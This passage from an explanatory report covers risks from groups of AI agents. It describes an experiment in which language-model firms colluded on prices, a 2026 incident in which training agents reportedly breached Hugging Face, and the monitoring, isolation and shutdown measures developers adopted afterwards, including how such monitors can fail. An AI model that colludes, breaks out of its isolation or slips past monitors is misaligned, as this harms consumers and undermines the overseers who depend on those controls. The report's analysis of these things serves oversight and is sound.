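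Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether penalties could work without proof of an agreement. Pairs of language models acted as competing firms that repeatedly chose how much of several products to supply, with 90 runs under each of three conditions. With no special rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reliably help. In the third condition, a separate program monitored the market for signs of coordination and imposed penalties from a published list, and severe collusion occurred in 5.6% of runs.

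This is good evidence that consequences can work better than instructions, but the program's task was much easier than a real authority's because it had every result at once. The fine needed to deter collusion depends heavily on the chance of detection. In the standard pricing market, a seller earns about 0.115 more per period with collusive prices than with competitive ones. If an authority has only a 1% chance of catching the seller in each period, the fine has to exceed 11.5, which is the extra profit from 100 periods. High prices can also have innocent causes, and larger fines do more harm when imposed by mistake.

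### What companies changed after July 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it was strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

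By November, OpenAI had also changed how agents could interact. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes training models without live internet access and using teams of models to test whether agents are properly isolated from each other. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

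A 35-second stop would be fast enough for an attack that lasts days, like the one in July, but slow for a market in which programs trade within fractions of a second.

Stopping quickly also depends on noticing the problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, it raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it already understood. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, 20,000 agents will also produce about 20 false alarms, and tired staff may dismiss the real one.

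Other changes focus on the model. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes an October revision of the principles that OpenAI wants its models to follow. The principles include faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that current models do not yet fully reflect them.

In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, deep access to its models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the decision to political pressure and to a voluntary agreement with the White House. The announced work covers training runs, alignment and monitoring. Adding controlled trials of many agents would make this work more useful for judging population-level risk.

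### Matching measures to four cases

The table compares what could have helped in each case. Some entries are judgements about measures that nobody tried at the time.

| Case | What could have given warning | What could have limited the harm | What would probably have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading crash | A simulation in which other traders react to a large sale when buyers are scarce | A pause in trading | A test of each program against recorded prices |
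| Coordinated prices | Forcing a price cut among the programs that actually compete | Penalties, or limits on shared data where the sellers use one supplier | A search for messages between sellers, or a rule that acts only on sudden price moves |
| Swarm of agents | A long group trial with impossible tasks and a shared service, plus monitoring of messages | Separate services, no internet access and a fast way to stop every agent | A threshold that rates one copy at a time, or a law that excludes research models |
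| Leap in one model's cyber skill | Direct tests of every release with the tools that users will have | Restricted access and quick repairs to vulnerable software | A limit on training computation if better methods caused the leap, or monitoring only of messages between agents |

No single measure covers all four cases, and even direct tests of a model can come too early. According to the AI Act passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better after its release. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests when users gain new tools or start to run the model in large groups.

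Price coordination is probably the hardest case to test, because no single organization runs an ordinary retail market. A competition authority would have to order the test and obtain the programs from several rival firms, each of which has a reason to keep its software secret.
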